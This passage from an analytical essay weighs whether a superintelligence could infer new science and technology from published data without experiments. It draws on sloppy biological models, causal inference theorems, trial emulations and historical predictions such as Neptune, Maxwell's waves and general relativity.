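Models of living cells also depend weakly on many of their details. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models of systems such as the cell cycle and circadian rhythms. They found that all 17 were "sloppy", meaning that a few "stiff" combinations of parameters control most of the behaviour, while "sloppy" combinations can vary enormously with little effect. In all but one model, the eigenvalues, which measure how sensitive the behaviour is to each combination, differed by a factor of more than a million. The sloppiest combination could therefore typically change over a thousand times as much as the stiffest for the same effect on behaviour.

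One of the models describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. The group had earlier fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. Every parameter was still uncertain by a factor of more than 50, yet the model precisely predicted how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of these predictions. This is good evidence that a reasoner can sometimes predict how a system will behave without knowing the values of its parameters precisely.

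Gutenkunst and colleagues then asked how well the model would predict if its parameters were measured directly. One prediction, about the activity of a protein called ERK, depends on 24 of the parameters. To make it as precise as the original fit did, an experimenter would have to measure all 24 to within 25%. For about 18 of the 24, knowing just that one parameter only to within a thousandfold range would probably make the prediction useless, even if the other 23 were measured precisely. An AI that built a cell model from published reaction rates could therefore fail because one rate was missing, but it might succeed without any of the rates if it fitted the model to records of whole-cell behaviour instead.

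More of the same data might not determine the rates precisely. Gutenkunst and colleagues simulated ideal experiments with a hundred data points per parameter, each point accurate to 10%, and in most of the models many parameters were still uncertain by more than 100%. But *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) disputes that sloppiness makes parameters impossible to estimate. Gutenkunst and colleagues also say that sloppiness depends on the data as well as the model, and that experiments designed to isolate each parameter would avoid it.

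A designer also needs to know whether the predictions stay precise in new conditions. Preston and colleagues give the example of the function f(θ) = 1 + 1/θ. If θ is 100 the output is 1.01, and if θ is 200 it is 1.005, so anyone measuring f with an error of 1% can hardly tell the two apart. Either value is good enough for predicting f, but if a new device depends on θ itself, its behaviour could differ by a factor of two. They warn that parameters that were unimportant when someone fitted a model can become critical when the model is used elsewhere, and a new technology is likely to be such a use.

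### A law can be in the data and still be hard to find

Identifiability concerns whether the data contain the answer. Extracting that answer can be a separate problem, as Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010) showed in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*. They assume ideal data, a snapshot that gives a system's later state for every possible starting state. The task is to find equations of motion that could have produced the snapshot. If the matrix E describes the snapshot and L the equations, this means finding an allowed L for which E = e^L.

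The difficulty resembles watching a wheel under a strobe light. A wheel that seems to have moved a quarter-turn between flashes may have made one and a quarter turns, or two and a quarter. A complicated system behaves like many such wheels, and only some combinations of whole turns give equations that never produce a negative probability. Cubitt and colleagues prove that finding a valid combination can be as hard as a logic puzzle in which one must label statements true or false so that exactly one in each listed group of three is true. With 100 statements, there are about 10³⁰ ways to label them.

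The puzzle is NP-complete. Nobody has found an efficient method for solving problems of this class, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If they are right, no efficient method can extract the equations from the data in every case. The proof covers both classical and quantum systems and allows for experimental error. Cubitt and colleagues also extend it to any number of snapshots.

The result limits a superintelligence as much as anyone else, but it concerns only the worst case. It doesn't show that any particular system is hard to analyse, or even that most are. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also NP-hard, yet programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. Cubitt and colleagues provide an algorithm that works for systems with few degrees of freedom. They add that the dynamics people meet in practice seem much easier than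 the worst case, though nobody knows quite why, and that theorists looking for fundamental laws can often rule out most equations on other grounds. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence would fail to find some law of interest, but it does refute the assumption that a finite intelligence can always find whatever its data imply.

### Short laws and long facts

Laws are easier to infer because they are short. One estimate mentioned earlier put the laws of physics at about 500 bits. The human genome has about three billion letters, which take six billion bits at two bits each. Solomonoff induction can learn a short law from little evidence, but it needs much more to learn a long list of historical accidents.

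A contingent fact, which the laws leave open, can be hard to infer even when it is short. titotal imagines an AI that has chatted with an employee for a week and must guess the employee's password on the first attempt. In an easier version, the AI learns from a note that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. But the employee's parents adopted the cat from someone else, so the AI would have to work out how a stranger the parents met once, twenty years ago, liked to name cats. Picking one name from a thousand equally likely ones takes only about ten bits of information, but the chat log may contain almost none of them. An AI with perfect statistics on cat names could guess the most common one, and would be right as often as cats are given that name.

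One could reply that weak clues add up. The employee's age, dialect and sense of humour might each correlate slightly with the name, and a hundred clues that each provide a tenth of a bit make ten bits. A similar approach works in genetics, where researchers predict height from thousands of DNA variants that each have a tiny effect.

This works only if the clues are largely independent. If the employee's slang, musical taste and schooling all reflect a childhood in Leeds in the 1990s, then once the AI has worked that out, they add little to what it can infer about the cat's name. The same limit applies to frames taken through the same distorted lens. The AI also has to know which names each clue makes more likely, and by how much. Geneticists learned how DNA variants relate to height from large numbers of people for whom both were recorded. Hardly anyone has recorded cats' names alongside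 samples of their owners' conversation, though social media might contain something close. There might also be an old photograph of the cat with its name in the caption, in which case the AI could just read the name.

Engineers face the same problem with materials. titotal notes that even an exact solution of the quantum equations would not give the precise electrical properties of a particular block of silicon, because those properties depend on the block's impurities and temperature. The supplier's records might narrow down the impurities if they cover the block's furnace and batch. Without such records, someone would have to test the block.

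## What observation alone cannot show about causes

Someone who designs a drug or a microbe needs to know what will happen when they change something. Much of the published record is observational data, recorded without setting the variable under study. An experiment intervenes by setting that variable from outside. Without an experiment, even unlimited observational data may not be enough to identify the effect of an intervention.

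### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels. The first, association, covers what one observation suggests about another, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. The second, intervention, covers what an action would do, such as whether an aspirin will cure a headache. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin. Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of y after seeing x, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability after someone sets x. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he gives the example of a shop that wants to change a price. Past sales data alone can't show what would happen, because customers may react to the change itself.

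Suppose that X and Y are each 1 half the time and 0 half the time, and that they agree 80% of the time. In the records, both are 1 in 40% of cases, both are 0 in 40%, and each of the two mismatches makes up 10%. At least three mechanisms would produce exactly these records:

- X is a coin toss, and Y copies X 80% of the time.
- Y is a coin toss, and X copies Y 80% of the time.
- A hidden factor is a coin toss. X always copies it, and Y copies it 80% of the time.

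If X causes Y, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.8. If Y causes X, or the hidden factor causes both, the probability stays at 0.5.

A billion more records would give a more exact estimate of the 80% but no evidence about which mechanism produced it. Each trial that sets X to 1 and checks Y would provide about 0.3 bits of evidence, so about 35 trials would typically give odds of a thousand to one on whether X affects Y. If X doesn't affect Y, a similar number of trials that set Y would distinguish between the other two mechanisms. With only the records, an ideal reasoner would have to rely on its prior, which would barely favor any of the three mechanisms because their programs are nearly the same length.

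*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that observational data almost never settle every question about the effects of interventions. The paper describes a system as a set of mechanisms, each of which computes one variable from other variables and unobserved background factors. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. The paper's causal hierarchy theorem implies that, for a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution, there is zero probability that observational data would settle every question about interventions, or that data from interventions would settle every question about what would have happened under different circumstances.

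Observational data alone never fully determine what interventions would do. If a system's variables depend on each other, the same data could always have come from another system in which a single hidden factor drives all of them and none affects another. If the variables look unrelated, one may still affect another. In one of the paper's examples, treatment and recovery look like two independent coin tosses, although treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. Bareinboim and colleagues note that "no amount of time or space for computation" makes up for the missing information about interventions, and neither does more data of the same kind.

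### What causal knowledge adds

The theorem shows that some questions stay open for a reasoner with no causal knowledge beyond the data. Another example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much a little causal knowledge can help. In an invented population, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. But 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% if nobody did. The drug looks beneficial because doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, who in this population all have a natural resistance to the disease.

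An analyst who knew that doctors prescribed the drug based only on blood pressure could get the right answer from the records, without an experiment. Among patients with high blood pressure, who make up 23.75% of the population, everyone who takes the drug survives. Among the rest, 1.6% of those who take it survive. Weighting the two groups by size gives a survival rate of 25% if everyone took the drug. But the analyst has to know how the doctors chose, a causal fact that the table of patients doesn't contain. A superintelligence might find it in medical guidelines or doctors' notes.

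Knowing the mechanisms would help even more. Bareinboim and colleagues say that where scientists have worked these out, as in Newtonian physics or parts of molecular biology, one can simulate any intervention. This is why premise 1 matters so much. Engineers can predict the load that an unbuilt bridge will carry because they know the mechanics and don't have to infer them from data on existing bridges.

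Experiments also leave some causal questions unanswered. Suppose that in a randomised trial, half the patients survive in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug might have no effect, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half. The trial's totals would be the same in either case, even though the difference would matter to a doctor.

### How many experiments are enough

Statisticians draw causal relations as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same pattern of independence among the variables, including independence once other variables are known. In the chain A → B → C, we learn nothing more about C from A once we know B. The same is true of the reversed chain A ← B ← C and of A ← B → C, where B causes both A and C, so patterns of independence in observational data can't distinguish these three graphs.

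Observational data can sometimes show which way a causal arrow points. They can identify the structure A → B ← C, in which two independent causes share an effect. For example, flat batteries and empty tanks are roughly unrelated among cars in general, but among cars that won't start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to determine which of N variables directly cause which others. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough and in the worst case necessary. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, the number is N − 1 for more than two variables.

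This reduction comes from numbering the variables in binary. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second randomises every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and leaves the other free to respond. The experimenter may also need a final round of plain observation to show which pairs are connected. For 20,000 variables, roughly the number of human genes that code for proteins, this takes 15 experiments instead of 19,999. If the experimenter can randomise only ten variables at once, the formula gives about 5,300.

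These numbers support clever planning, but they depend on generous assumptions. Eberhardt and colleagues assume no hidden common causes, no bias in which cases enter the sample, and no feedback loops, which are common in living cells. They also assume that each "experiment" is large enough to reveal every independence without error. They mention gene suppression as an application, but point out that suppressing a gene is not the same as randomising its activity. The theorem is good evidence that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than a plodding human team. It doesn't show that a superintelligence could do without experiments, except where observation alone determines every arrow.

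### Hormones and heart disease

Doctors in the United States wrote 13.6 million prescriptions for menopausal hormones in 1982 and 31.7 million in 1992. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* recounts that hormones appealed partly because women who took them seemed to have much less heart disease. A 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies estimated that women taking oestrogen alone had 0.70 times the heart disease risk of other women, and those taking oestrogen with progestin had 0.66 times the risk.

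The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned over 16,000 women to the combined hormones or a placebo. After about five years, the women on hormones had 1.29 times the rate of coronary heart disease (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63) and 1.41 times the rate of stroke. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, in 2002. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that a separate arm testing oestrogen alone ran until 2004 and found no significant increase in heart disease.

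Part of the disagreement between the cohorts and the trial came from how long women had been taking hormones when researchers began following them, rather than from healthier women choosing hormones. According to *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference*, the risk of a heart attack rises in the first years of combined therapy and later falls. The cohorts had enrolled women who were already taking hormones, most of whom were past the period of higher risk. The Women's Health Initiative also followed women who chose for themselves whether to take hormones. When analysts grouped these women by how long they had been taking the drugs, the results for heart disease were consistent with the trial.

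Age may matter too. Women in the trial were 63 on average, and many were over ten years past menopause. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* gives the trial's relative risk of heart disease as 0.89 for women less than ten years past menopause, 1.22 for those ten to nineteen years past it, and 1.71 for those twenty or more years past it. Hormones started early could therefore be harmless or even protective, though subgroup comparisons are weaker evidence than the trial's main result.

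The episode gives some support to the view that scientists waste evidence. In 1998, a better analyst might have asked about women who had heart attacks after starting hormones but before any cohort enrolled them. But the analysts who reconciled the cohort results with the trial already knew what the trial had found. Without it, that better analyst would have had several plausible corrections to choose from and little data on the first year of treatment to test them.

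### Imitating trials with insurance claims

Researchers can now test more systematically how far observational data can replace a trial. In an emulation, they write down the design of a real trial, then search existing records for patients who would have qualified and who happened to take one treatment or the other. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports emulations of 32 drug trials, carried out in the RCT-DUPLICATE project using three US insurance claims databases. The researchers matched patients who started one drug with similar patients who started the other, balancing more than 100 characteristics, and registered each protocol before comparing outcomes.

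The matching often helped a great deal. In the diabetes trial LEADER, patients on the drug had 0.87 times the rate of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths. The raw claims data gave a ratio of 0.57, which made the drug look more than three times as effective as it was, and matching moved the ratio to 0.82. Matching wasn't enough for IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease. The trial found a benefit, with a ratio of 0.85, while the claims data suggested harm, with a ratio of 1.22 before matching and 1.13 after.

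Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, later pooled 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. Both groups separated the emulations that could copy the trial's design closely from those that could not:

| Emulations | Number | Correlation with trial results | Estimate within the trial's 95% interval | Same result on statistical significance |
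|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 66% | 75% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, close | 16 | 0.93 | 88% | 94% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, loose | 16 | 0.53 | 50% | 56% |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 69% | 50% |
| 2026 review, close | 62 | 0.83 | 79% | 58% |

The close emulations show that good observational data can sometimes substitute for an experiment. But Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials that looked feasible to emulate, and they divided them into close and loose only after seeing the results. The broader review found weaker agreement. *Target trial emulation in oncology* compared 21 emulations with their trials, and only nine agreed on both the size of the effect and its statistical significance.

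Researchers also ran almost all of these emulations after the trial results were published, when they could have known the answer. RCT-DUPLICATE included two real predictions. For the diabetes trial CAROLINA, the ratio was 0.91 in the claims data and later 0.98 in the trial. For PRONOUNCE, a trial of prostate cancer drugs, the figures were 1.35 and 1.28. In both cases, neither the claims data nor the trial showed a statistically significant difference between the drugs. These results are encouraging, but two cases are very few. Wang and colleagues cite a less encouraging earlier comparison by Hemkens and colleagues of 16 observational studies of routine health data with trials published later. The observational studies tended to exaggerate the benefits of treatment markedly.

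Better reasoning could remove only some of these errors. Disagreement was more likely when treatment began in hospital, because insurance claims don't show the drugs patients receive there. No analysis of the claims could recover that information, though hospital records might supply it. Every emulation also needs patients who have already taken the drug.

### Interventions already on record

The best reply to this argument is that the published record includes the results of millions of interventions, including drug trials, gene deletions, chemical reactions and crop experiments. Under the causal hierarchy theorem, associations alone can't establish the effects of interventions, but a superintelligence that reads the literature starts with a great deal of experimental data as well. Some trials were never published, but the published ones cover an enormous range of causes.

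Genetic inheritance also provides natural experiments. Mendelian randomisation uses the fact that a parent passes on one of two copies of each gene, more or less at random. Suppose a gene variant lowers the level of a blood protein by 10%, and people who carry it have 5% fewer heart attacks. Diet or wealth is unlikely to explain the difference, because inheriting the variant is much like being assigned to the treatment group at conception. If the variant affects the heart only through this protein, lowering the protein by 10% for life reduces heart attacks by about 5%. Geneticists can use genetic databases to test many such causes without giving anyone a drug.

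Mendelian randomization uses inherited genetic variants as natural experiments, for example to test whether a risk factor causes heart disease. It needs a variant that changes that risk factor, and it fails if the variant also affects the heart by another route. A small change that lasts from birth also may not have the same effect as a large one that starts at sixty. A superintelligence could probably find many more usable natural experiments than geneticists have, and this seems to be one of the more promising ways to get new causal knowledge from existing data.

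An AI system can also learn how to experiment from records of other people's experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained an agent to imitate an expert in a simulated world of five variables, A to E, with different causal links in each episode. The expert intervened on every variable to see what it affected, then chose the intervention that would raise a target variable the most. In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly, but the researchers tested the agent in worlds where D was the main influence on E. The agent ran the experiments, discovered the link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much better than those of simple rules based on correlation.

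In a harder version with ten variables, the agent received a cue about which five mattered. It correctly experimented on combinations of variables that it had never seen an expert test. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model trained only to predict text could learn such strategies from a few worked examples with explanations.

This result shows that a system trained on text can learn more than correlations. The agent learned how to find causes, but it still had to intervene in each new world to find them. A follow-up test confirmed that observation alone wasn't enough. The result is therefore stronger evidence that an AI could plan experiments well than that it could do without them.

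### What nobody has tried

Some questions remain open because nobody has intervened on the variable and nature hasn't varied it in a useful way. For example, no insurance database has records of people taking a newly invented molecule. Trials of similar molecules give clues, but small chemical changes can make a drug toxic. Similarly, if a drug against ageing is ten years old, there are no data on what it does after forty years of daily use.

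Untested combinations are a larger gap. Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make roughly 200 million pairs and more than a trillion sets of three. A complete record of the effects of deleting each gene alone would not show what happens when two are deleted together. If two genes do the same job, deleting either one may have no visible effect, while deleting both kills the cell. A superintelligence might guess from similar sequences that two genes back each other up, as biologists already do. It could be confident about an untested pair only if it knew the mechanism well enough to calculate the outcome.

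## Predictions that came before the experiment

Physicists and astronomers have sometimes known a mechanism well enough to calculate something nobody had yet observed. These cases are the best historical support for the first three premises, because someone had the laws, enough recorded facts and a calculation that a person could finish. But every one of them started from measurements, and usually experimenters used the prediction to decide where to look and still had to do the experiment.

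### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Earlier observers had recorded it 17 times and mistaken it for a star (Krajnović 2016, *The contrivance of Neptune*). No orbit based on Newton's law and the pull of the known planets would fit both the old sightings and the new ones. Astronomers suggested that the old observations were bad, that a comet had hit Uranus, that some medium was slowing it down, that it had a massive moon, or that Newton's law failed so far from the Sun.

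Urbain Le Verrier took up the problem of Uranus's unexplained motion in Paris in 1845 and concluded that an unseen planet was responsible. According to Laskar's *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), he reworked sightings that went back to 1690, chose 262 newer ones, and filled about 1,300 pages with calculations, apparently all in his own hand. He took his first guess at the planet's distance from Bode's law, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets that had no theory behind it. Johann Galle received Le Verrier's predicted position in Berlin on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, 52 arcminutes (just under one degree) from it. Galle's younger colleague Heinrich d'Arrest had suggested comparing the sky with a new star chart, and Neptune was a "star" missing from the chart.

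Le Verrier predicted Neptune's direction correctly but got much of the rest wrong. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019) reports that he put the planet at 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and gave it 36 times the Earth's mass, while the true figures are 30 and 17. He had claimed that the distance must lie between 35 and 37.9. A heavy planet far away pulls on Uranus much as a lighter, closer one does, so the data mostly constrained the mass divided by the square of the distance. His value for that ratio was about 1.5 times the true value, while his mass was 2.1 times the true mass.

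The prediction of Neptune's position spared astronomers a search of the whole sky, but they still used a telescope to find the planet. A good enough reader might have found it without one by comparing later star catalogues with the logbooks of Jérôme Lalande's observatory in Paris, where observers had recorded Neptune as a star on two nights in May 1795.

In 1859 Le Verrier applied the same method to the anomaly in Mercury's orbit and proposed a planet closer to the Sun, which became known as Vulcan. The idea was reasonable. Batygin and colleagues calculate that a planet of about three Earth masses, circling the Sun every three days, would have produced the whole effect. But Vulcan doesn't exist, though astronomers looked for it for decades and sometimes believed they had seen it (*Prehistory of Transit Searches*, 2018). Le Verrier was the leading expert on planetary orbits, and only one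 of the two similar anomalies he explained with an unseen planet turned out to have that cause.

### Maxwell's waves

James Clerk Maxwell began with some eighty years of experiments on electricity and magnetism, including Michael Faraday's discovery that a changing magnetic field drives a current. Longair (2015), in *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’*, describes the mechanical model that Maxwell used in 1861–62. He imagined space full of spinning vortices with small idle wheels between them. A changing electric field shifted the wheels slightly, and Maxwell counted that shift as an extra current. With this current added, the known laws implied waves that travel through empty space at

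speed = 1 ÷ √(ε₀μ₀)

where ε₀ and μ₀ are constants that set the strength of electric and magnetic forces. Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had already measured the combination he needed, without using light except to read their instruments. Their result gave 310,740 km/s. Maxwell compared it with Hippolyte Fizeau's figure for the speed of light, which appears as 314,858 km/s in the extract from his 1865 paper in The Physics Hypertextbook. The two differ by 1.3%, and Maxwell concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave.

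*The c equivalence principle and the correct form of writing Maxwell's equations* (2010) reports that Weber and Gustav Kirchhoff had also noticed the match but didn't take it as a hint that light was electrical. A major conclusion could therefore be drawn from published numbers, but only once someone had the right theory. The numbers were recent, though, because when Faraday speculated in 1846 that light might be a disturbance along magnetic lines of force, there were, as Maxwell remarked, no data to calculate its speed.

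Few physicists in continental Europe accepted Maxwell's theory. Most German physicists preferred theories by Weber and Franz Neumann in which electric forces act instantly at a distance, and Hermann von Helmholtz had devised a compromise. Experiments in Berlin in 1874–78 fitted Neumann's, Maxwell's and Helmholtz's theories equally well, according to *On Essential Incompleteness of Hertz's Experiments on Propagation of Electromagnetic Interactions*. In 1879 Helmholtz urged his student Heinrich Hertz to attempt a decisive test. Hertz declined because he expected the effect to be barely observable.

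*Heinrich Hertz and the Development of Physics* (Mulligan, 1989) describes how Hertz returned to the problem. In 1884 he derived Maxwell's equations by a new route, which convinced him that he should measure the speed of long electric waves in air. He built a spark transmitter and used a wire loop with a small adjustable gap as the receiver. The sparks he had to see in the gap were about a hundredth of a millimetre long and lasted about a microsecond. He used standing waves to measure a wavelength of about 9 metres, multiplied it by the frequency he had calculated for his circuit, and showed in early 1888 that the waves travelled at a speed of the same order as that of light. He then reflected and polarised shorter waves, and bent them with a prism of pitch that weighed over 450 kg.

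Hertz's experiment came 26 years after Maxwell's calculation. Hertz knew from theory which experiment was worth doing and roughly what to build, but not that light would affect his sparks. He noticed that side effect by accident, and it turned out to be the photoelectric effect.

Djajadikerta argues in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly but "would never have found radio". That seems right for a system that only fits curves. But Maxwell predicted radio waves using only such measurements, the speed of light and a talent for analogy, so the argument doesn't apply to a system that looks for simpler laws.

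### What Einstein had

By 1912 Einstein had four things to work with when he thought about gravity:

- Experiments had shown that gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on a body, equals inertial mass, which determines how hard the body is to accelerate, to about one part in a billion.
- His own special relativity of 1905 ruled out influences faster than light, while Newton's gravity acted instantly.
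- Riemann's geometry of curved spaces dated from 1854.
- Astronomers knew about Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds a century.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) traces Einstein's route to general relativity. In 1907 Einstein realised that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity, which suggested that gravity and acceleration were the same thing. In 1912 he asked the mathematician Marcel Grossmann for help. They came very close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. The draft theory they published in 1913 accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century of unexplained precession in Mercury's orbit. Einstein gave it up in 1915, announced on 18 November that his new equations gave the right figure for Mercury, and presented the final version a week later.

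The mistake over Newton's law caused a delay of about two years, and correcting it required no experiment. Zahavy thinks current AI systems could in principle find such errors by systematically checking which assumptions conflict. A superintelligence would presumably have corrected the mistake much sooner, if it had made it at all.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, where they call the theory "clearly correct" before the 1919 eclipse on the strength of Mercury's orbit. They dismiss the rule that only new observations count as a crutch for a civilisation with hindsight bias and cheating scientists. Bayes's rule is on their side to the extent that the date of an observation doesn't appear in it. What matters is how easily a false theory could have matched the observation. Einstein gave the astronomers' figure in 1915 as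 45 arcseconds, plus or minus 5. Suppose that a false theory with no adjustable numbers could have given any shift from −100 to +100 arcseconds. It would have landed in that range one time in twenty, so the match was worth a little over four bits. (Vulcan could match the figure too, but only because astronomers could choose its mass and orbit to fit.)

Four bits of evidence would not be enough to establish such a strange theory. Most of the case for it in 1915 came from how much it explained with so few assumptions. Einstein also knew the size of Mercury's anomaly in advance and had dropped a draft that didn't match it, which slightly weakens the evidence. Mercury alone therefore doesn't justify calling the theory "clearly correct", though a careful reader in 1916 could reasonably have thought it well ahead of its rivals.

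Good photographs of an earlier eclipse could have exposed an error in Einstein's prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight. His preliminary figure, from 1911, was about 0.85 arcseconds, which is about half the true deflection. A German expedition travelled to Crimea to test this in August 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped it. By the time Arthur Eddington and Frank Dyson organised the 1919 expeditions, Einstein had corrected the prediction to 1.75 arcseconds by theory alone. Measurements from the two sites gave 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds.

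Yudkowsky and Soares see Einstein's work as a demonstration of how much a clever person can deduce from limited observations. Zahavy agrees that Einstein had very little data, but argues that it was too little for induction, the inference of general rules from many observations, to have produced the theory. Newton's predictions were almost perfect, so a system that looked for compact descriptions of the data might have kept Newton's theory and added the hypothetical planet Vulcan. On Zahavy's account, Einstein got his starting assumptions by imagining the physical experience of someone in an accelerating box. Zahavy calls this kind of step abduction, the invention of a hypothesis to explain something surprising, and believes that large language models are structurally incapable of it. He grants that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest.

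These positions are more compatible than they sound, since Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly discussing how to confirm a theory and Zahavy is discussing how to think of one. Zahavy argues persuasively that nobody would reach curved spacetime by fitting planetary positions, but he gives too little weight to the other evidence. If inertial and gravitational mass are separate quantities, their agreement to one part in a billion is a coincidence of about 30 bits, unless the theory adds their equality as an extra rule. Special relativity also contradicted Newton's theory of gravity, and Zahavy himself thinks an AI could notice that. His claim about language models rests on one historical case, though researchers have begun to test such systems directly. Even if he is right about them, a superintelligence that wasn't a language model might not have the same limit.

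### The positron and some quicker cases

In 1928 Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that was consistent with both quantum mechanics and special relativity. It needed few measured inputs, mainly the electron's mass and charge, and it correctly gave the electron's spin and magnetism. But it also had solutions with negative energy. Dirac proposed that electrons fill nearly all of these negative-energy states and that an empty one would behave like a positively charged particle. At first he thought these holes were protons, the only positively charged particles then known. Robert Oppenheimer objected that the electron in a hydrogen atom would then quickly fall into the hole and destroy the atom, and Hermann Weyl showed that a hole must have the same mass as an electron. In 1931 Dirac accepted that the equation implied a new particle.

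Carl Anderson photographed the positron's track in August 1932, while he was studying cosmic rays in California. He wasn't testing Dirac's idea, so theory neither replaced the experiment nor prompted it. In 1930 Chung-Yao Chao had already found that lead hit by gamma rays gave off unexpected radiation of about half a million electronvolts. Physicists later recognised that this radiation came from electrons and positrons annihilating. A better theorist could probably have predicted the positron in 1930 and cited Chao's result in support.

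Other predictions needed very different amounts of measured input and time:

| Prediction | Made | Found | Main measured input | What experimenters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega-minus, a heavy relative of the proton | 1962 | 1964 | Masses of related particles | Found it close to the predicted mass |
| Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | Short range of the weak force | Searched a wide range of masses, because the theory left the mass open |
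| Bose–Einstein condensation, in which atoms of a gas share one quantum state | 1925 | 1995 | Spectrum of heat radiation | Spent decades learning to make gases cold enough |
| Topological insulator, which conducts only at its edges, in mercury telluride | 2006 | 2007 | Electronic properties of two semiconductors | Made layers on either side of a predicted thickness |
| Superconductivity of compressed hydrogen sulphide near 200 K | 2014 | 2015 | Very little specific to the material | Compressed it after an earlier calculation suggested about 80 K |

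Hydrogen sulphide is the best example for premise 3. Mikhail Eremets's group in Mainz squeezed the gas to about 1.5 million atmospheres and found that it conducted without resistance at up to 203 K. The sample had turned into a compound with more hydrogen, H₃S. Defang Duan and colleagues had calculated 191 to 204 K for that compound at a somewhat higher pressure, using the quantum mechanics of electrons and a conventional estimate of how strongly they repel each other. However, the experiment was prompted by a different calculation, which was for the wrong compound and predicted less than half the measured temperature.

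### Counting the failures

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed minimal SU(5), the simplest theory that merges the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces, which implies that protons decay. Physicists extrapolated the measured strengths of the forces to energies nearly a hundred billion times higher than today's largest accelerator reaches, and calculated an average proton lifetime of roughly 10²⁹ to 10³¹ years. At that rate, a detector holding several thousand tonnes of water in an Ohio salt mine should have recorded many decays, but by 1983 it had found none. This put the lifetime for the expected kind of decay above about 6 × 10³¹ years, and later experiments raised the limit beyond 10³⁴ years.

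Many theorists also expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the particles predicted by supersymmetry, in which every known particle has a heavier partner. Light enough partners would have explained why the Higgs boson isn't far heavier. The collider has taken data since 2010 and has found none. The expectation was wrong, but this doesn't refute supersymmetry, because the theory doesn't specify the partners' masses.

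A list of successful predictions leaves out the failed ones. Ten successes could have come from twelve attempts or from a thousand. Historians remember the positron Dirac predicted better than the seven planets that W. H. Pickering predicted between 1909 and 1932.

One can make a rough count of successes and failures for a single method, inferring unseen planets from orbital anomalies and similar patterns. Batygin and colleagues, who themselves propose an undiscovered ninth planet, review earlier attempts and name fifteen planets proposed between 1846 and 1932, of which only Neptune was real. The search for Percival Lowell's Planet X led his observatory to Pluto in 1930, but Pluto has about 1/3,200 of the mass that Lowell's calculation required. The anomalies behind Planet X were not real, and a 0.5% correction to Neptune's mass removed them after the Voyager 2 spacecraft flew past Neptune.

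One in fifteen is not a fair base rate for scientific prediction in general. Pickering alone accounts for nearly half the list, and his guesses were hardly independent. A fair rate would require a register of predictions written down before anyone knew the results, including those nobody tested. It would also require a rule for how specific a prediction must be, since "a planet beyond Neptune" is much easier to satisfy than a position in the sky. The register would need to include each theorist's confidence, because a superintelligence that gave Vulcan a 30% chance wouldn't have been badly wrong.

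The success rate would also depend heavily on the type of prediction. Theorists routinely succeed when they apply a well-tested law to a well-measured system. Le Verrier predicted when Mercury would cross the face of the Sun in May 1845 and was wrong by only 18 seconds. SU(5)'s prediction of proton decay, which extrapolated far beyond any measurement, failed. Most proposed technologies use ordinary matter at ordinary energies, so hydrogen sulphide and mercury telluride are better guides to them than proton decay is. But theorists predicted only a few properties of each material, while a working device may depend on hundreds of such predictions. Even a complete register would leave out discoveries that no theory had predicted.

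## Discoveries that known laws did not foretell

Some discoveries surprised physicists even though they already knew the equations that govern the material. These discoveries are a good test of premise 3, the claim that a superintelligence could compute the consequences of known laws and facts with the resources available to it.

### The postcard argument

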